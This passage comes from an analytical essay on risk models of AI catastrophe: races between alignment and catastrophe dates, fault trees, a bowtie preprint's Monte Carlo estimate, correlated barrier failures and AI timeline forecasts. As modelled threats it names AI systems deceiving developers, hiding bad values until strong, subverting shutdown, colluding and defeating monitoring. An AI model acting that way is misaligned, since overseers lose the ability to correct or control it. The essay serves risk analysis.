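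The estimate depends on the spread of the dates as well as their medians. The survey's median date for a catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, depending on how the question was asked, and the median date for solving alignment was 2060. If every run used the medians, alignment would always arrive three to six years too late. If both dates instead follow bell curves, with the centre for alignment five years later, alignment comes first in 4% of runs when each standard deviation is two years and in 36% when each is ten. Unlike uncertainty about independent step probabilities, uncertainty about dates changes the mean risk, because it changes how often alignment comes first.

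Froolow held the step probabilities at their means so that nobody could attribute the result to a sampling trick. He adds that it makes no difference to the answer. The identity for products explains why. If the probabilities vary independently of each other and of the dates, then

mean risk = (product of the mean step probabilities) × P(AI catastrophe comes first)

Drawing the probabilities at random would therefore give the same mean, and any change from the ordinary chain must come from the last factor.

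### What the race changed

The risk of catastrophe from uncontrolled AI fell from 9.8% in the ordinary chain to 6.7% in the race. Another outcome therefore came first in about a third of the cases that the chain counts as AI catastrophes. (One sentence of the essay mistakenly calls this an approximate 30% *increase* in the risk, but the figures and the rest of the essay describe a decrease.) The total probability of a bad outcome fell by less than 3.1 points, because some of the probability moved to nuclear war, totalitarianism and other bad outcomes.

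Two things suggest that the fall is too large. First, only about 20% of respondents dated alignment strictly before catastrophe, compared with a third in the model. The unrelated catastrophes explain part of this difference, but mixing respondents' answers may explain some of it too. Suppose one respondent expects catastrophe in 2040 and alignment in 2050, and another expects them in 2060 and 2070. If the model draws the two dates independently, as Froolow's synthetic forecasts did with probabilities, one combination in four has alignment in 2050 and catastrophe in 2060, so alignment comes first a quarter of the time even though neither respondent expects it to.

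The other reason is that the model may count the benefit of alignment research twice. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% risk from AI this century already allows for the effort people will probably put into reducing it. Froolow's respondents may have made the same allowance when estimating each step's probability. If they did, the race subtracts that benefit a second time. Froolow tries to avoid this by limiting the chain's alignment step to the possibility that alignment is so easy it takes no work, but respondents may not have read the question that way.

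### How much a year of delay is worth

A model with dates can also show what happens if AI arrives earlier or later. In Froolow's model, moving the invention of AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk from uncontrolled AI. He estimates that one year of delay raises the chance of a good future with AI by about 0.1 percentage points, though he doubts that the model is sophisticated enough for this estimate.

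McAleese guesses that a year of delay lowers the risk by about one percentage point, ten times Froolow's 0.1 points. Most of this gap comes from the starting level of risk, which is 9.8% for Froolow. McAleese puts the risk at 50% if developers had built superintelligent AI in 2022, and assumes that alignment research reduces it linearly to zero over about 50 years. Each year of delay therefore removes about a fiftieth of the starting risk in McAleese's estimate and about a hundredth in Froolow's, so their relative rates differ only by a factor of about two.

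The absolute figure matters for deciding whether delay is worthwhile, because delay leaves more time for other catastrophes. Using Ord's estimates, McAleese puts the combined existential risk from natural disasters, nuclear war and environmental damage at 0.003% a year. Engineered pandemics and other future technologies add about 8% over the century, or 0.08 points a year if spread evenly. A gain of one point a year easily outweighs these risks, but a gain of 0.1 points barely does. Froolow's 0.1 points is already net of the unrelated catastrophes in his own model. McAleese adds that delay could raise the risk from AI itself, because cheaper hardware would let more organisations build dangerous systems.

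### Does alignment have to be solved all at once?

Froolow admits that it is probably unrealistic to assume alignment is solved at a single moment. However, a sudden solution at an unknown date can give the same average risk as a gradual one, as long as the survey dates describe the whole curve of progress. If a sudden solution is equally likely to arrive at any time between 2030 and 2080, a catastrophe due in 2055 has a 50% chance of going ahead. If research instead removes 2% of the original risk every year from 2030, half of the risk is left in 2055, so the average is the same.

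Froolow defined a solution to alignment as one that removes all risk, so partial progress before that date does not lower the estimate. This may overstate the risk. If unfinished research prevented a quarter of the catastrophes that still occur once the model accounts for the order of events, the estimate would fall from 6.7% to 5.0%. The definition could also understate the risk, since a "solution" might leave some risk behind. If it left a quarter, and if the whole fall from 9.8% to 6.7% came from alignment, the estimate would be 7.5%. Froolow also tried a version in which people could prevent catastrophe with a reliable test for whether an AI is aligned, and the risk fell considerably further. He presents this version as exploratory, and it assumes that governments would act on the test.

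His model also makes time the only limit on alignment research, although money, expertise or computing power might matter more. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) accounts for both time and computing power. Gan's model covers the period from the full automation of software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge S, which multiplies the monthly hazard of irreversible loss of control by e⁻ˢ, so research reduces the hazard gradually and never eliminates it.

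Gan takes the main risk figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, the risk over the whole period is 75%. Under strict regulation it is about 40%, and Gan represents this regulation as a 12-month pause at the start. Fitting the model to these figures implies that each month of safety research at its usual level removes 8.3% of all later hazard. The speed of research depends on its share of the computing power, with diminishing returns. Applying the formula to three versions of the same pause shows how much this matters:

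| Use of computing power during a 12-month pause | Speed of safety research | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All of it serves customers | 0.5 × usual | 57% |
| Safety research keeps its usual 5% | usual | 40% |
| Safety research also gets the 50% freed from capability research | 2.16 × usual | 15% |

Although all three pauses last a year, the remaining risk differs almost fourfold between them. In Froolow's model they would all have the same effect. The percentages are illustrative because, as Gan stresses, nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes.

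The date of a pause matters as well. Gan separates the hazard of having a system of a given capability, which accumulates every month, from the hazard of advancing to a stronger one, which does not depend on speed. A year's pause at the start adds very little risk because the first systems are not very dangerous. Near the end of the period, keeping the strongest system running for one more month carries a risk of over 40% in Gan's scenario, which assumes that the two kinds of hazard are equal at full speed. Delay is therefore much safer before dangerous systems exist than after. Froolow's experiment measured only the safer kind of delay, because it moved only the invention date.

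### A fault tree with uncertain gates

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision Analysis* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) describes a fault tree for AI that improves itself repeatedly, becomes far more intelligent than humans and takes control of the world. Froolow later reviewed three online forums and concluded that Carlsmith's was the only published structural model of AI risk, but Barrett and Baum's had been published earlier. They gave no probabilities, which may be why people looking for estimates missed their model.

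The top of the tree has six conditions joined by AND. They are that superintelligence of this kind is possible, somebody builds the initial self-improving AI, containment fails, human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail, the AI does not adopt safe goals by itself, and nobody deters it from acting on unsafe ones. *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) expresses this as a product of six probabilities, so at this level it has the same form as Carlsmith's chain.

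The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel disagree partly about the order of events. Bostrom thinks that an AI with bad values may learn to hide them until it is strong enough to take over. Goertzel thinks it would reveal them before it could deceive anyone. Baum and colleagues treat this as a disagreement about the probability that containment fails. A model could represent the order directly by comparing the date of the AI's first visible misbehaviour with the date it becomes able to conceal misbehaviour.

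Below the top level, the tree has OR branches as well as AND branches. Developers could build the initial AI by designing something new *or* by emulating a human brain, and emulation requires scanning a brain *and* translating the scan *and* running the simulation. An attempt to make the AI's goals safe can fail in five ways, including bad theory and bad implementation, and each can happen before or during the AI's self-improvement. The attempt fails if any one of these ten failures occurs. If each had a probability of 5% and they were independent, the attempt would fail 40% of the time. Splitting every failure into two and giving each part 5% would raise this to 64%. Carlsmith warned that extra steps can make a chain's estimate too low. Similarly, extra OR branches can make a tree's estimate too high.

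Barrett and Baum are unsure whether some gates should be AND or OR. One concerns four kinds of safety measure that developers could build into the AI: safe goals, stable goals, openness to correction, and anything else. Perhaps one of these is enough, or perhaps all four are necessary. Another gate raises the same question about the two stages at which people can act, before and during self-improvement. They mark both gates "AND/OR?" and suggest trying every combination, possibly with a probability for each. With an invented probability of 50% that each built-in measure fails, and 50% that the measures taken during self-improvement fail, the four combinations give these results:

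| Built-in measures | Stages | Probability that the goals are unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Any one is enough | Either is enough | 3% |
| All four are necessary | Either is enough | 47% |
| Any one is enough | Both are necessary | 53% |
| All four are necessary | Both are necessary | 97% |

The inputs are identical in every row. No amount of research on the five probabilities would reveal which row is right.

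Such ambiguities are easy to miss in prose. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if limits on self-improvement fail *or* if containment of the resulting superintelligence fails. Their next sentence restates this with an *and*. If each safeguard independently has a 50% chance of failing, the chance that containment fails is 75% under the first version and 25% under the second. The second makes more sense, since either safeguard would be enough to stop the AI.

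The tree does not specify when events happen, but its makers recognise that building the initial AI earlier could raise or lower the risk. There would be less time to make the AI safe, but it might also improve itself more slowly on older hardware and be easier to contain.

### Making the choice of model an input

Jackson and colleagues observe that experts on catastrophic AI risk disagree about the structure of the scenarios as well as the numbers, and that most existing work discusses several scenarios instead of modelling this uncertainty explicitly. Sensitivity analysis can include structural uncertainty by treating the choice of model as another input. The analyst gives each candidate model a weight. Each Monte Carlo run draws a model according to these weights, then draws values for that model's other inputs.

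The variance of the output then has two parts:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | M]) + E[Var(Y | M)]

Here Y is the risk and M is the model drawn. The first part is the variance *between* models, which measures how far apart their mean estimates are. The second is the average variance *within* them, which comes from their uncertain inputs. Dividing the first part by the total gives the first-order index of the choice of model.

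In the earlier example, two safeguards are each equally likely to have a 10% or a 90% chance of failing. If catastrophe requires both to fail, the mean risk is 25%. In a second model, one failure is enough, and the mean is 75%. If the two models are weighted equally, the overall mean is 50%. Each model's mean is 25 points from it, so the variance between the models is 25² = 625. The variance within each model is 1,056, which brings the total variance to 1,681. The choice of model explains 37% of this total by itself, compared with 24% for each safeguard. The last 15% is an interaction among all three, so the total index of the choice of model is 52%.

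The same calculation gives a very different answer for Froolow's two models. The ordinary chain gives an estimate of 9.8% and the race gives 6.7%. Each is 1.55 points from their average, so with equal weights the variance between the models is 2.4. The distribution of his synthetic forecasts implies a standard deviation of at least 8 points within the chain. Even if the race shrinks that spread in proportion to the risk, the average variance within the models is at least 47. The choice of model therefore explains at most about 5% of the total variance.

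The switch to a race lowered the mean by a third, while the spread in the step probabilities doesn't change it. The switch therefore matters a lot to someone who needs a single probability, even though it explains little of the disagreement among forecasts. This seems compatible with Froolow's view that structure deserves at least as much attention as the inputs. It makes sense to report each model's mean alongside the share of variance.

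The weights are hard to justify. In fields with plenty of data, analysts can give more weight to the models that predicted past events better, but there is no such record for AI catastrophe. In the safeguard example, moving the weights from 50:50 to 90:10 in favour of the first model lowers the mean from 50% to 30%, and the share explained by the choice of model from 37% to 18%. Adding a near-copy of the first model and weighting all three equally also gives that structure two thirds of the weight without any new evidence for it.

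A more serious problem is that the variance between candidate models measures only how much they disagree. If they all leave out a route that would add 10 percentage points to the risk, the mean is 10 points too low, but the variances and indices are the same as if every model had included it. Froolow's chain and race models both use Carlsmith's steps and the same survey, so an error in the steps or the survey would affect both estimates without showing up in the comparison. Adding models helps only if they come from people who would make different mistakes.

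### Estimating the parts or the whole

Asking experts directly for the overall risk avoids the need to choose a structure. Whether this works better than multiplying their answers to narrower questions is disputed. A team that models AI-assisted cyber attacks reports that experts find narrow questions easier and agree on them more readily. The team also cites studies from 1988 to 1996 in which breaking a question into parts improved estimates, but concedes that they may not apply to models like its own.

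One critic replies that easier agreement is a poor reason to prefer narrow questions. If experts agree about every part but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the parts fit together, and the modeller's structure hides that disagreement. For example, the cyber models treat the number of attacks and the damage per attack as independent, although profitable attacks would attract more attackers and push defenders to spend more. An expert who estimates the total damage can account for these effects.

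The team answers that experts asked directly for a total may each be imagining a different scenario, so nobody can tell whether they disagree about the facts or about the question. It has not tested the two methods against each other, partly because a full set of expert estimates for one attack scenario took eight weeks and cost $10,000. It would like to collect both kinds of estimate and use the direct ones to find where its models are unrealistic.

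This also seems the most useful approach for loss of control, since experts who are already answering questions can give one more number with little extra effort. The gap between the superforecasters' overall estimate and the product of their medians is hard to interpret, so it is better to compare each person's direct estimate with the product of that person's estimates for the steps. If the direct estimates are consistently higher, people may be thinking of routes to catastrophe that the chain leaves out, or they may have estimated the later steps without imagining that the earlier ones had happened. Asking them which it was would help show whether the structure or the answers need to change.

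## A 2026 bowtie model of loss of control and the independence assumption

*Monte Carlo Probabilistic Assessment of Loss of Human Control Over Advanced AI* (June 2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, quantifies a structure similar to Barrett and Baum's fault tree. It estimates a median probability of 12.8% that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070. The appendix lists every input, so anyone can recalculate the results and see what they depend on.

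### From six threats to 12.8%

The model is a bowtie with loss of control at its centre. On the left are six threats. Each threat has a probability of arising and two or three barriers that might stop it, such as alignment techniques, monitoring or international governance. Humans lose control if a threat arises and all its barriers fail:

P(path) = P(threat) × P(barrier 1 fails) × P(barrier 2 fails) × …

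The overall probability is the sum of the six paths' probabilities. For deceptive alignment, in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' goals, the threat's most likely probability is 20% and its three barriers fail with probabilities of 60%, 50% and 45%. The path therefore contributes 0.20 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.45 = 2.7%.

| Threat | Probability of the threat | All its barriers fail | Path |
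|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | 15% | 10.8% | 1.6% |
| Power-seeking | 18% | 11.0% | 2.0% |
| Deceptive alignment | 20% | 13.5% | 2.7% |
| Values that humans can no longer correct | 12% | 12.4% | 1.5% |
| Subverted shutdown | 14% | 15.6% | 2.2% |
| Malicious misuse | 10% | 24.8% | 2.5% |

These most likely values add up to 12.4%. Misuse is the least likely threat but contributes the second-largest share of the total, because it has only two barriers and the others have three. Adding a third barrier to the misuse path, with a 50% chance of failing, would lower the total by 1.2 percentage points, so the estimate depends partly on how many barriers the modellers listed.

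Each input has a triangular distribution, whose probability density rises linearly from the lowest value to a peak at the most likely value, then falls linearly to zero at the highest. For the deceptive alignment threat, these values are 15%, 20% and 30%. Several threats have ranges that, like this one, extend further above the most likely value than below it, which raises the mean total to 12.9%. In the published simulation of 1,000 runs, the median was 12.8% and 90% of results fell between 11.3% and 14.4%.

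The right side of the bowtie covers six consequences, from infrastructure collapse to extinction, each with a severity score out of 10 and its own barriers. The preprint reports an expected severity of 1.85 "conditional on the top event", meaning once humans have lost control, and infers that the barriers would keep the average outcome fairly mild. But its formula multiplies each severity by the probability of losing control. The appendix values give 14.1 without that factor and 1.8 with it. The 1.85 therefore already allows for the 87% chance that humans keep control, and it says little about how bad things would be if they did not. (A score of 14 on a ten-point scale is possible because the formula adds up consequences that can occur together.)

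### What moves the estimate

The preprint's one-at-a-time analysis sets each group of inputs to its lowest and highest values. The estimate ranges from 8.2% to 17.9% when all six threat probabilities are varied together, and from 11.5% to 14.1% when alignment techniques are varied. Governance and shutdown mechanisms each change the estimate by about 5% to 6% in relative terms, and access controls by about 4%. The preprint concludes that the starting probabilities of the threats matter most, followed by alignment techniques.

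This ranking compares a group of six inputs with groups of three, two, two and one. Larger groups tend to have larger effects because more inputs move. The table shows the results recalculated from the appendix, with the other inputs at their means, and divides each swing by the number of inputs in the group. The recalculated risks are within 0.2 points of the two published ranges. The last three rows are groups that the preprint did not test.

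| Group | Inputs | Risk at lowest and highest values | Swing in points | Swing per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat probabilities | 6 | 8.2% to 18.0% | 9.8 | 1.6 |
| Alignment techniques | 3 | 11.5% to 14.3% | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| Governance | 2 | 12.1% to 13.7% | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Shutdown mechanisms | 2 | 12.2% to 13.7% | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Access controls | 1 | 12.3% to 13.4% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Controls on computing power | 3 | 11.4% to 14.4% | 3.0 | 1.0 |
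| Interpretability and monitoring | 2 | 12.0% to 13.8% | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| All barriers | 17 | 6.9% to 21.6% | 14.7 | 0.9 |

Threat probabilities still have the largest effect per input, but access controls rise from last to second among the published groups. Controls on computing power, which the preprint left out of this analysis, have a larger effect than alignment techniques. Treating all 17 barriers as one group reverses the main conclusion, because together they change the estimate more than the six threats do.

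Dividing a group's swing by its number of inputs isn't always the right correction. If a research breakthrough would make alignment techniques work better against every threat, the three inputs for those techniques should move together, and the group's full swing is the relevant figure. It is harder to think of one discovery that would lower the probabilities of both recursive self-improvement and malicious misuse. A group makes sense if a single development could plausibly change all its inputs, and the analyst should say what that development is.

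A global analysis avoids the choice of groups, at least while the inputs are independent. The six threat probabilities account for 56% of the variance, the 17 barriers for 42% and interactions for only about 1%, as calculated with the formulas for products and sums. The most important single input is the probability of malicious misuse, at 20%, followed by the probability of deceptive alignment, at 14%. Interactions are small because the input ranges are narrow, so the usual objection to one-at-a-time analysis, that it misses interactions, has little force here, and the assumption that the inputs are independent is a much bigger problem.

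### Why the interval is so narrow

Varying only the threat probabilities moves the estimate between 8.2% and 17.9%, yet the 90% interval when every input varies is only 11.3% to 14.4%. The interval is narrower because the simulation draws each of the six threat probabilities independently, while the sensitivity analysis moves them all up or down together. In a typical simulation run, some draws are high and others are low, so they partly cancel out. A risk of 17.9% is more than four standard deviations above the mean, so it would almost never appear in 1,000 independent runs.

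The size of this effect follows from the variance of a sum. Suppose a model adds n paths, each with mean m and standard deviation s, and any two paths have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the total contains the n variances and a covariance of ρs² for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs:

Var(total) = ns² + n(n − 1)ρs² = ns²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Taking the square root and dividing by the mean of the total, nm, gives the relative spread:

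standard deviation ÷ mean = (s ÷ m) × √[(1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n]

If six equal paths are independent, the relative spread of their total is √(1/6), or 41%, of one path's. If they are perfectly correlated, the total has the same relative spread as one path. The next table uses six equal paths that resemble the bowtie's, each with a mean of 2.15% and a standard deviation of 0.46 percentage points, and approximates the total with a normal distribution.

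| Correlation between paths | Standard deviation of the total | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 points | 11.0% to 14.8% |
| 0.5 | 2.1 points | 9.4% to 16.4% |
| 1 | 2.8 points | 8.4% to 17.4% |

The mean is 12.9% in every row. The formula also shows that a model can look more precise just because it has more paths. If the modeller described the same risk with 24 independent paths instead of six, each with the same relative uncertainty, the interval would be half as wide. With a correlation of 0.5 between paths, no number of paths could bring the relative spread below 71% of a single path's.

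The appendix's ranges don't quite reproduce the published interval. Independent draws from them give a standard deviation of 1.14 points and an interval of about 11.1% to 14.8%, which is 3.7 points wide instead of the published 3.1. Sampling noise in 1,000 runs would normally change the width by only about 0.1 points. The cause is unclear, especially as the same ranges reproduce the mean and group results well.

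The preprint presents the narrow interval as a sign that the model is robust under its assumptions, and contrasts it with a range of 10% to 80% that the company Gladstone AI collected from experts. But the model's input ranges are much narrower than the disagreement among experts. The superforecasters and Carlsmith differed by a factor of eight on a single step, whereas the widest range in the bowtie spans a factor of three and no barrier's range spans more than a factor of 1.7. Narrow input ranges and independent draws would produce a narrow interval even if the estimate were inaccurate.

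### One barrier, several draws

The 17 barrier inputs represent only 11 kinds of barrier. Alignment techniques and controls on computing power each appear on three paths, and governance and monitoring each appear on two. Every path shares at least one barrier with another path. A repeated barrier has the same most likely value and range on each path, but the simulation draws its failure probability separately for each one. In one run, alignment techniques might have a 38% chance of failing against self-improvement and a 52% chance of failing against deception, as if the uncertainties about the two probabilities were unrelated.

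A nuclear plant may have many pumps of the same type, whose failure rates are all estimated from the same data. If the data understate the rate for one pump, they understate it for all of them. Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) call this the state-of-knowledge correlation in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They address it by drawing the failure rate once per simulation run and using that value for every pump in the group.

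Applying the rule to the bowtie's repeated barriers widens its interval from 11.1%–14.8% to about 10.7%–15.2%. The mean stays at 12.9%, because the repeated barriers are on different paths and the model adds the paths' probabilities. In a reactor, two similar pumps are often on the same path, where both must fail. Sharing a draw then raises the mean as well, as correlated steps do in a chain.

This correction is often small for reactors. *How to Treat SOKC Effects in PSA Quantification* (Choi, 2017) cites a comparison of several plants in which ignoring the correlation hardly changed the mean. Choi attributes this to the many different kinds of failure that contribute to core damage and to the use of plant-specific data, which reduces the reliance on shared data. Neither reason applies well to a model with six paths and no record of the event it describes.

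The bowtie's inputs also share knowledge beyond the repeated barriers. Many of its figures come from the same few works, including Carlsmith's report and Ord's book, and the preprint infers a figure for many barriers because no direct one was found. If those works are too optimistic about AI in general, most of the inputs will be too low at once. In the extreme case, where every input is at the same percentile of its range, the 90% interval runs from 6.4% to 23.5%. The mean also rises slightly, to about 13.6%, because the inputs within each path are high or low together. The actual dependence between inputs is presumably somewhere between this case and full independence, but the preprint reports only a version of the latter.

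### When the barriers fail together

The failures themselves can depend on one another, just as the estimates can. Drouin and colleagues warn that correcting for one kind of dependence does not correct for the other. Two pumps might fail in the same flood even if engineers knew each pump's failure rate exactly. Likewise, an AI system able to deceive its developers might defeat both the training meant to align it and the monitoring meant to catch it.

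Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate how much the independence assumption can matter with an example of ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten techniques fail together is one in ten billion. If the techniques always fail in the same circumstances, that probability is 10%, and using all ten gives no more protection than using one.

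Dung and Mai checked seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail, such as sudden jumps in capability or collusion between AI systems. Learning from human ratings, learning from AI ratings, and using a weaker system to supervise a stronger one all fit easily into current training methods, but they share almost all their weaknesses. Other combinations look more promising. For example, debate between AI systems and direct intervention on a model's internal representations have largely different weaknesses. Dung and Mai call these theoretical judgements exploratory and don't estimate a correlation that a modeller could use.

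An analyst can calculate bounds even without an estimate of the correlation. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues explain in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (2004) that the probability of several events all happening can never exceed that of the least likely one. The probability that all three barriers against deceptive alignment fail is therefore at most 45%, compared with 13.5% under independence. The path could then contribute up to 9% to the total instead of 2.7%. If barrier failures overlapped as much as possible on every path, the total would be 37.7% instead of 12.4%, with no change to any input.

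Dependence between paths has the opposite effect. An AI system that seeks power may also subvert its shutdown mechanism, and adding the probabilities of the two paths counts such a case twice. If the barriers are independent, the probability that at least one path leads to loss of control could be anywhere from 2.7%, if the other five paths do so only when the most likely one does, to 12.4%, if no two do so together. The model avoids double counting by assuming that the threats are mutually exclusive. The six threat probabilities could then add up to at most 100%, but their sum exceeds this in about one run in ten and reaches 128% when all six are at their highest values. Treating the six paths as independent would lower the total only from 12.4% to 11.8%, so assuming mutual exclusivity affects the result much less than assuming independent barriers.

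The authors state that they treat the barriers as independent. They also give alignment techniques the same 45% wherever they appear, although the barriers that have already failed differ from path to path. This makes it hard to defend the multiplication by reading each barrier's figure as conditional on the earlier barriers having failed, as in Carlsmith's chain.

The paper describes its inputs as subjective and highly uncertain. It warns that the model may underestimate correlated failures and that severity could rise significantly if barriers fail together. It recommends stress tests and further sensitivity analyses, for example with faster AI progress. These warnings are right, but they are hard to reconcile with a headline interval only three points wide.

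### Adding dependence to the model

A modeller can add dependence between inputs without changing their ranges by using a copula, a function that describes how the inputs' percentiles vary together. By Sklar's theorem, any joint distribution can be split into the inputs' individual distributions and a copula, so the modeller can choose these separately.

The most common type, the Gaussian copula, borrows its pattern of dependence from correlated bell curves. With one shared factor, each run of the bowtie would go like this:

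1. Draw a shared number f from a standard bell curve, and a private number e for each input.
2. For each input, calculate z = √ρ × f + √(1 − ρ) × e.
3. Convert z to a percentile, and take the value at that percentile of the input's own triangular distribution.

Suppose ρ is 0.5 and a run draws a shared number of 1.2, with private numbers of 0.3 for self-improvement and −0.4 for deceptive alignment. The z values are 1.06 and 0.57, which correspond to the 86th and 71st percentiles. The threat probabilities are then 17.3% and 23.5%, both above their most likely values of 15% and 20%. Correlating all six threats this way, while keeping the barriers independent, widens the 90% interval to roughly 10% to 16%.

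*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) uses a Gaussian copula in an invented example about deliveries. Errors in forecasting demand slow warehouse picking, which affects delivery. Replacing all three stages with AI lowers the chance that the total cost or time exceeds 30 units from 17% to 5%. But the average of the worst 5% of outcomes rises from 50 to 63, because Perrier gives each AI stage a small chance of an unusual failure. The example shows how to put a copula into a model of AI risk, but it has no version with independent stages, so it doesn't measure how much the dependence contributes.

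Copulas with the same correlation can behave differently at the extremes, so a modeller has to choose a copula as well as a correlation. With a Gaussian copula and a correlation of 0.5, if one input is in its top 1%, the other is too about 13% of the time. For the top 0.1%, this falls to about 5%. With a t-copula, which Perrier lists as an alternative, the figure can stay above 25% however extreme the threshold. Ferson and colleagues find a similar ambiguity for events. For two events with probabilities of 29% and 22% and a "correlation" of 0.2, one standard formula gives a 10.1% chance that both happen and another gives 7.0%. Nobody has the data to choose between such options for AI catastrophes, so a modeller should probably try several.

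Experts can discuss a shared latent factor with a real-world meaning, such as how hard alignment is, much more easily than the correlation between two barriers. If alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and each of three barriers fails 10% of the time when it is easy and 90% when it is hard, all three fail 36.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% under independence.

The factor can also enter the sensitivity analysis as an input in its own right. (If the common cause has no input of its own, Shapley effects can divide the variance among the correlated inputs.) When one factor produces all the correlation between n equal paths, its share of the total's variance is

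nρ ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With six paths, a common cause would account for 60% of the variance in such a model if the correlation between paths were 0.2, and 86% if it were 0.5. Even a fairly weak common cause would therefore explain more of the uncertainty than everything else combined, but the published bowtie has no input for one.

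## Models of AI progress and the inputs that set its speed

Fast AI progress could be a common cause of several failures. Most of the barriers in the bowtie model rely on people having time to notice that a system is misbehaving, work out why, and then correct it or shut it down. If AI systems become much more capable in the meantime, the correction may no longer work, so fast progress could weaken alignment techniques, monitoring and governance together. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that sudden increases in capability would leave less time to put safeguards in place.

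Several groups have built models of this pace that output dates and rates, such as the year in which AI can do all of a company's programming, rather than probabilities of catastrophe. To estimate risk, an analyst has to add a component that relates speed to loss of control, such as Gan's monthly hazard or Froolow's race. But the models alone can show which inputs determine how much time people would have.

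### Davidson's compute-centric model

In 2023, Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy published a model that starts from a guess at how much computing power it would take to train an AI that can do all cognitive work, and estimates when developers will have that much. It measures *effective compute*, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Investment and better chips increase the computing power, and research increases the efficiency. As AI automates more tasks, it speeds up research and the wider economy, so effective compute grows faster.

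The Full Takeoff Model's two main outputs are the date of AGI and the length of the "takeoff" leading up to it. AGI means AI that could fully automate cognitive labour, and takeoff starts when AI could automate 20% of that labour and ends at AGI. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* presents a Monte Carlo simulation of 10,000 runs. According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the median date is 2045 and the median takeoff lasts 3.6 years, assuming AGI arrives before 2100.

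Different inputs can drive the two outputs. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold every year, and full automation takes 10,000 times as much of it as 20% automation. The takeoff then lasts four years. If both requirements turn out to be 100 times higher than expected, AGI arrives two years later, but the takeoff still lasts four years. An input can therefore be the most important one for the date and hardly matter for the time available during the takeoff. (In Davidson's model the requirement has some effect on the length as well, because growth isn't steady.)

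Epoch AI also published an analysis of which inputs matter most, but describes it as superficial. Epoch AI ran a second full simulation with more aggressive assumptions about one input, the computing power needed to automate all tasks. Computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson expected. His preferred settings gave a date of about 2040, but with updated figures the model's median moves to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

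### The curve in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, came with a model of when AI would become a "superhuman coder". One version extrapolated the *time horizon*, a measure from the research organisation METR. An AI with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

The model started from a horizon of 15 minutes that doubled in 4.5 months. The forecasters gave roughly 40% probability to a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, objected that this choice largely determined the result. titotal, a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym, pointed out that the doubling times form a series with a finite sum:

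4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

On the superexponential curve, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whether it starts at 15 minutes or a nanosecond. The horizon that a superhuman coder needs also has surprisingly little effect on the timing. One forecaster put it at 1.5 months of work and another at 10 years, 80 times as long. Starting from 15 minutes, and assuming 2,000 working hours in a year, the curve reaches these horizons after about 29 and 37 months. Steady doubling would take 45 and 73 months.

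The 10% had no uncertainty in the original model, even though it was one of the most influential numbers in it. A global sensitivity analysis would have given it an index of zero, because an input that never varies can't explain any variance. At 5% the horizon would become infinite after 90 months, and at 15% after 30. (The caption of a graph on the *AI 2027* website gave the figure as 15%.)

The data did not determine the shape of the curve either. METR had measured only 11 AI models, and titotal fitted two curves to them about equally well. By 2030, one curve reaches an infinite time horizon and the other a time horizon of a few months. titotal also ran the forecasting model backwards and found that it implied AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%.

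Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland replied for the AI Futures Project. They accepted several corrections and paid titotal a $500 bounty, but defended the main conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They agreed that their choice of superexponential curve was fairly arbitrary, but found titotal's alternative less plausible. They expected doublings to get easier at long horizons, since going from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks probably takes less new skill than going from one-day to ten-day tasks. They also argued that a model restricted to factors with good data would leave out some highly relevant ones.

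Lifland and Kokotajlo's reply partly supports the criticism. The updated model gave a probability of about 25% to 40% for superhuman coders by the end of 2027. They said this probability would be significantly lower, though still above 10%, for someone confident that growth has no built-in acceleration. The forecast therefore depended heavily, but not entirely, on the curve.

*AI 2027* has also held up better than the critique might suggest. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Brendan Halstead, 2026) estimates that AI has progressed at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. This is only weak evidence for the scenario's curve, because quite different curves stay close together for the first year or two.

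### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced this model with the AI Futures Model, which predicts when an *automated coder* will arrive and how quickly AI will progress from there to superintelligence. An automated coder is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.

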